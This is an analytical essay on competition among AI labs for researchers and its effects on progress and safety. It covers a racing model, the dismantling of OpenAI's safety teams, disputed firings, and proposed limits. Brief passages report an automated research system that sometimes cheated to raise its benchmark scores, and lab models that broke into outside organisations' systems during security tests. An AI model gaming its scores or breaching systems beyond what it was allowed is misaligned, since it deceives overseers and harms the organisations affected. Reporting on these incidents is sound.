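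Even the lower estimate of $60 billion comes to $30 billion per researcher. The researcher in the earlier example, worth $100 million a year to a lab, would need 300 years to add that much. Investors must have been reacting mainly to what the departures suggested about Google. Shazeer and Jumper presumably knew a good deal about its unreleased work and chose to leave anyway. Webull, citing CNBC, reports that at least five of Google's core AI researchers had left for rivals within seven days.

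Neither man said publicly why he was leaving. Kahn doubted that money was the main reason, and thought it would be worse for Google if Jumper had found a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic. Investors had other reasons for concern, since Google's best models often ranked outside the top five on benchmark leaderboards that June and its frontier releases were about four months apart.

In *Alphabet*, the investment research firm Morningstar kept its fair value estimate for Alphabet's shares at $433, arguing that Google still had its own chips, data centres and very popular products.

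Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 5.4% on 5 August, when Jeff Dean's departure became public, according to *Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits* (2026). On the same day, Google announced that Demis Hassabis was giving up day-to-day control of DeepMind, so the effect of either change cannot be isolated. Peers, in *Wall Street Sends Google a Message*, reports a larger fall of 7% on a day that summer when the company raised its spending plans. Investors evidently cared at least as much about Google's spending as about who was leaving.

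### Whether hiring speeds up progress

When a researcher moves, one lab's gain is partly another's loss. Suppose a researcher would contribute $100 million a year at Google and $110 million at OpenAI. OpenAI may have to pay more than $100 million a year to outbid Google, but the field gains only $10 million a year. Labs can therefore offer enormous pay packages while the field makes very little extra progress.

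The field gains most when a move gives a researcher better access to compute, as Shazeer's move to OpenAI may have done. His earlier return to Google may have helped in a different way. TMTPost's *谷歌一夜蒸发15000亿，只因失去了两个人* repeats an industry rumour that he found a deep bug in Gemini, and that fixing it made training much more efficient. If that is true, his return improved a frontier model by more than the next-best engineer had managed.

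Methods spread faster when people move between labs. Competition also creates more well-funded labs, which can test ideas that the large companies would reject. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up working on recursive self-improvement, built a system that proposes ways to improve AI training, runs the experiments and keeps what works. Kahn reports that the system achieved the best known results on three benchmarks, including an 18% improvement in processing time across 235 small calculations that chips perform when they run AI models. These were narrow tasks with clear goals, and the system sometimes cheated to get better scores.

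But the field loses research time whenever people move. Suppose a researcher accomplishes little for three months while changing labs. If they stay at the new lab until two years after leaving the old one, they must be about 14% more productive than before to make up for the lost time. If they stay only until nine months after leaving, they must be 50% more productive. Such short stays happen in China as well as at Meta. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* cites Chinese media reports that Pang Tianyu, a principal researcher on Tencent's models, had left after less than nine months.

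Reorganisations can disrupt researchers who never wanted to move. Microsoft transferred a group called AI Frontiers from its research arm to Microsoft AI, and the group's leader, John Langford, left in November 2026. According to Mint's *Who is John Langford?*, he described his new managers' philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research". Microsoft has not publicly responded, and according to its website the group is continuing its work. At Google DeepMind, staff quoted by TMTPost described widespread frustration and complained that the lab had slipped to third or fourth place.

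New labs may also duplicate one another's work. Singh reports that only slightly more than half of the research-led start-ups that The Economist counted had published any code, so the others could be spending money on experiments that another lab has already tried.

Whether a researcher's move advances the frontier depends partly on whether the new lab is ahead or behind. Researchers who left OpenAI for Meta in 2025 took their experience to a company that was behind, which mainly helped it catch up. Moves from Google to ByteDance or from OpenAI to Tencent probably help China's labs catch up too. In 2026 Shazeer and Jumper went to labs that were ahead of Google on many rankings. An improvement at such a lab is more likely to produce a model better than any before it, so these moves could speed up progress at the frontier while leaving the other labs further behind.

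Independent measures suggest that progress sped up before the expensive hiring began. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score on its capabilities index had risen almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before. Meta's hiring campaign started 14 months after April 2024, so it can't have caused the change. METR tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months.

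METR's later study of Anthropic found a further acceleration after October 2025, when labs were competing intensely for researchers. But METR attributed most of that acceleration to AI. Tadepalli disputed METR's figure and attributed more of the acceleration to compute for experiments. Under either explanation, hiring from other labs can account for only a small part of it, although some of those recruits may have helped build the AI that contributed to the rest.

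The evidence therefore suggests that hiring has mostly moved skilled researchers between labs. The evidence is weaker about long-run effects, because high pay may persuade more students to enter the field, and they would not yet appear in these measures.

### Better evidence than announcements

Figures on how labs divide their compute would be better evidence of what their leaders expect than team names. A company that kept increasing the share of chips for long-term research while paying customers waited would be giving up easy revenue. Google did something closer to the opposite in October 2025, when it agreed to supply Anthropic with a large amount of computing power while its own researchers were competing for chips, as TMTPost reports. Leaders who were sure that AGI was imminent, and that only the first lab to build it would benefit, would be unlikely to rent their chips to a rival.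 However, Google has a stake in Anthropic's success, and Morningstar sees the partnership as a way for Google to depend less on Gemini.

The share of research that AI does is better evidence about the pace of the whole field than hiring or new teams are, especially if several labs measure it the same way. Anthropic already publishes such an estimate, but it relies on ratings from the company's own models. A lab could also automate many experiments without learning much from them, so observers would need to compare the share with how quickly the lab's models improve on outside tests.

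Staff retention can indicate whether insiders think their lab is falling behind. The most useful figure would be the number of senior researchers who stay after their shares vest. According to Kahn, Google has given some DeepMind researchers options that vest faster than usual. These researchers have less to lose by leaving, so if they stay, that is stronger evidence of confidence in the lab.

Retention figures are also hard to interpret without the reasons for each departure. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and told WIRED that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". He warned that the technology was becoming dangerously powerful, so his departure does not suggest that he had lost confidence in what the company could build.

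## Effects on safety work

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought rivalry was leading the labs to take too much risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had presented a small mathematical model of that concern more than a decade earlier. Competition for researchers changes several of the quantities that affect the danger in the model.

### A model of the race

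In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, so a high μ means capability matters more than skimping on safety.

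Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the cut brings a benefit of εse/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the cost equals the benefit, which happens at

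s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Two teams would choose complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to catch up. If teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team. If it chose a higher level, the second-best team would gain by choosing a lower one. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when μ = 2.

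| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge of teams' capabilities usually increase the danger here. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk slightly if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

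### What hiring changes

Researchers who leave to found labs increase the number of teams, while licence-and-hire deals reduce it. A new lab adds to the danger only if it has some chance of winning, and few recent start-ups could win without much more computing power.

Recruits also tell their new employers roughly how far a competitor has got. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research resembled the case in which no team knows any team's capability, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Labs now compare their released models on public benchmarks, and people who change jobs know about the unreleased ones. According to the table, knowing more about competitors matters a good deal in a race between two teams but hardly at all in a race among five.

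The effect on the leader's advantage may be larger. Suppose e is 1, every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is 0.6 ahead. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the second team hires people who halve the gap, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If the leader hires them instead, its lead grows and it can be more careful. Meta's recruiting in 2025 therefore looks worse in this model than a move from a trailing lab to the leader.

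If a few researchers really are worth $100 million a year, then skill matters a lot (μ is high) and labs have less to gain by skimping on safety. Competition for researchers could either raise or lower enmity between labs. Employees with a fortune in one lab's shares lose more if a rival wins, but many of them have friends at that rival. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on either safety or enmity.

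The model fits today's labs badly in some respects. It assumes a race with one winner and one finishing line, whereas labs release new AI systems every few months and can correct some mistakes. Customers also pay for reliable systems, so some safety work helps a lab compete. The model assumes that teams know exactly how much risk each precaution removes, which no lab knows. It also treats each team as a single person, so it leaves out disagreements between a lab's managers and its safety staff.

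### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to that. Its chips came from a budget that managers reassessed every quarter, and they routinely refused the team's requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

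The promise was also vague. One source said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation that put the team's actual share at 1% to 2%. That share could have been consistent with the last schedule, but OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year, long before any large final instalment was due.

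Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team together. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips got worse after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, which Sutskever had voted for. Sutskever stayed on the payroll but never returned to work, and nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about chips. Another source said the shortage had existed since the team was formed. The five sources' account fits O'Reilly and Tushman's finding that independent teams achieve little without a senior executive's support.

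Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people, and Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that it was folding the team into its broader research. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and argued for rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was developing, with less emphasis on theoretical work about future ones. That approach to safety is defensible, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had promised the team compute.

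Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* describes him as co-lead of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. His move shifted experience from one leading lab to another. Assuming the two labs were equally likely to build the first very powerful system, the move would reduce the overall risk only if he could do better work at Anthropic, for example because he had more chips.

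Fortune (2024) names eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by August, including John Schulman, who also went to Anthropic. OpenAI has since reorganised its other safety and mission teams.

| OpenAI team | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI more intelligent than people | OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Policy and preparation for AGI | OpenAI dissolved it in autumn 2024; Miles Brundage and Rosie Campbell left |
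| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic risks | Two heads gave up the job within a year; OpenAI spread the work across several teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven staff |

Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI explained the changes at Preparedness by saying it had put all safety governance under one committee, the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. The departing head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had chosen to become an intern on a healthcare team, and OpenAI had moved his predecessor to research on reasoning, so neither left the company in protest.

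OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is easy to confuse with Superalignment, but it was much smaller. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the aim of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Its disbanding is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's technical safety research. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and now studies how AI will change the world.

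Disbanding a safety team doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of safety work. Staff who move into the groups that build models may influence those models more than a separate team would. But they no longer have a leader who can argue for their share of computing power, or a budget that outsiders can compare with the lab's public promises.

### Resignations and dismissals in autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Both companies said they were pausing some tests while they added safeguards.

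Coxon, who was not a safety researcher, announced his resignation on 9 September. NDTV Profit's *'Gambling With Our Lives'* (2026) describes him as a pretraining researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had grasped this but had convinced themselves that they must stay in the race because a less careful company would otherwise win. He called this a "hubristic gamble". According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he suggested that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

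Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (AP report in The Times of Israel, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development*). The company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

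In the best-known departures from OpenAI that autumn, the company fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the beginning of October. All three worked on safety or alignment. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the incident.

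The three researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

- Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property.
- Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job".
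- Jasmine Wang said the company fired her for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for work, she said, and had failed to get the IT department to remove it.

All three believed these reasons were a pretext. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In its statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

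OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule while doing work the company had requested. Competition makes such disputes more likely, because labs restrict information partly to stop departing staff from taking it to a rival, but outside evaluators need some of the same information to do their job.

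OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and agreed with the three researchers that it should preserve people's ability to monitor its models. The access these assessors receive will be better evidence of the company's intentions than either side's statements.

### Meta and Virtue AI

Meta tried to acquire safety expertise the same way it had acquired model builders. In June 2026 it hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of the start-up Virtue AI, along with members of their team. According to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026), Virtue AI made tools that attack a customer's AI system to find its weaknesses and others that block harmful behaviour while the system runs. An internal Meta memo called safe and reliable systems "foundational". Leiphone's *独家解读丨为什么是 Virtue AI？* reports that at least one other company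 was also interested in buying the start-up.

By 2 October Meta was letting them go. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Gold that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned" and blamed clashing work styles. He said Meta Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

The episode lasted little more than three months, too short for a new team to change how a division of thousands of people builds models. It doesn't prove that Meta lost interest in safety, because its model builders have sometimes left just as quickly. But Virtue AI had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and a US government standards body. When one lab hires a team like this, its competitors may lose a supplier, and they gain nothing if the arrangement fails.

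### Whether staff can restrain their employers

Scarce researchers could also make labs safer by threatening to leave. In the earlier example, losing one top researcher costs a lab about $100 million a year. Suppose the lab could earn an extra $300 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model early. It would still profit if one top researcher resigned in protest, but not if ten did and replacing them took a year.

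Safety researchers usually influence less of a lab's compute, so they have less bargaining power under the formula. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when leaving is easy, an organisation loses its best critics, because the people who care most about its quality tend to go first. OpenAI's safety staff could easily find jobs at Anthropic in 2024, and those who moved could no longer argue with OpenAI's managers from within.

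The strongest evidence of employees' power is the letter OpenAI's staff sent to its board in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He returned within five days of his dismissal.

The OpenAI staff letter shows that employees can overrule the people who legally control a lab, but not that they will do so for the sake of safety. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's nonprofit mission, but they had accused Altman of a lack of candour without naming a particular safety problem. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

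Shares can also discourage former employees from criticising a lab. Kahn reports that OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it, and that people who refused to sign would also lose their shares. Altman said in May 2024 that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork.

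Anthropic's appeal to recruits such as Leike and Schulman is better evidence that researchers can reward an employer that stresses safety by joining it. If many researchers prefer such a lab, its competitors have a reason to improve on safety too. But Anthropic also employs researchers who worry about safety to build more capable models, work that Coxon had done, so its reputation may help it race faster.

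In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading labs signed an open letter calling for "pacing", a term Jasmine Wang had coined for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. Coxon's posts in September reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention, which grew when the labs' chief executives called for a slowdown.

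Three days after Coxon resigned, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The timing suggests that public criticism by employees can influence a lab, although the break-in had already given OpenAI a good reason to act. The publicity probably had more effect than the loss of Coxon's work.

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Managers who need these employees have a reason to listen to them, but neither company has said that it withheld a model because its staff objected.

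### Pay at public bodies

Governments need some of the same experts to check the labs' claims. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compared base pay for technical jobs in Europe and at METR.

| Employer | Technical jobs, base pay per year |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| European offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google | $241,000 to $422,000, with some jobs above $724,000 |

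The best-paid technical expert at the AI Office earns less than half the bottom of the labs' range. The figures for the two public bodies come from official pay scales and job advertisements, while the labs' figures come from Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay. These self-reported figures exclude shares, which made up about two-thirds of the average package at OpenAI's London office. But EU officials pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, so the gap in take-home pay may be smaller.

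Lawyers and policy experts face a similar pay gap. The AI Office pays them on the same scale as its technical staff, while the labs' European offices pay them about $199,000 to $290,000.

The AI Office enforces the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. These rules let developers choose safety measures they consider "appropriate", so the office needs people who can tell when a developer has chosen badly. It had about 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, but that total included economists, lawyers and people promoting AI research. Independent experts who drafted the EU's code of practice for these models recommended 100 people for the office's safety unit alone. METR, which concentrates on a narrower set of risks, had 30 people.

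Slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities also make it hard for the AI Office to fill jobs. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the office has no clear plan for obtaining the chips it would need for its own tests, whereas the UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

Better salaries would cost little by the labs' standards. Raising the pay of 100 people from the middle of the AI Office's range to the middle of METR's would cost about $19 million a year. Matt Deitke's reported package at Meta averages more than three times that per year. The EU could afford the increase, but the Commission's pay grades would make it hard to grant.

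### Competition and the calls for limits

By November 2026, some leaders of the competing labs were asking for limits. Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, and Meta reportedly supports an immediate ban on unconstrained recursive self-improvement. Mark Zuckerberg had earlier held that developers should set their own pace without outside regulation, according to *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속* (전, 2026).

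On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits that would rise only if safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to cooperate but objected that labs could easily game this measure.

The racing model helps explain why a lab might sincerely want a limit and still break it. With μ = 2 and e = 1, five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, each choose a safety level of 0.4 and have an expected payoff of 0.08. If all five agreed on complete safety, each would still win a fifth of the time, but its expected payoff would rise to 0.2. Any one team could then secretly cut its safety to 0.9, which would raise its chance of winning to 25% and its expected payoff to 0.225.

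Competition for staff adds to this temptation. Suppose a researcher has $10 million of unvested shares and the lab's share price halves because it has stopped at an agreed limit. A competitor outside the agreement needs only $5 million to replace those shares, and can also offer work on stronger models. The labs can't prevent this by promising not to hire from one another, because such agreements are generally illegal. A limit that covers every serious competitor would be easier to keep, since none of them could attract researchers by offering to exceed it.

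Researchers moving between labs could also make it harder for a lab to hide that it had trained a model above the limit. Many people would have to keep quiet, and some of them would soon work for a competitor. But the confidentiality agreements that protect training methods could also stop them from reporting a violation, so the labs would have to make an explicit exception for such reports.
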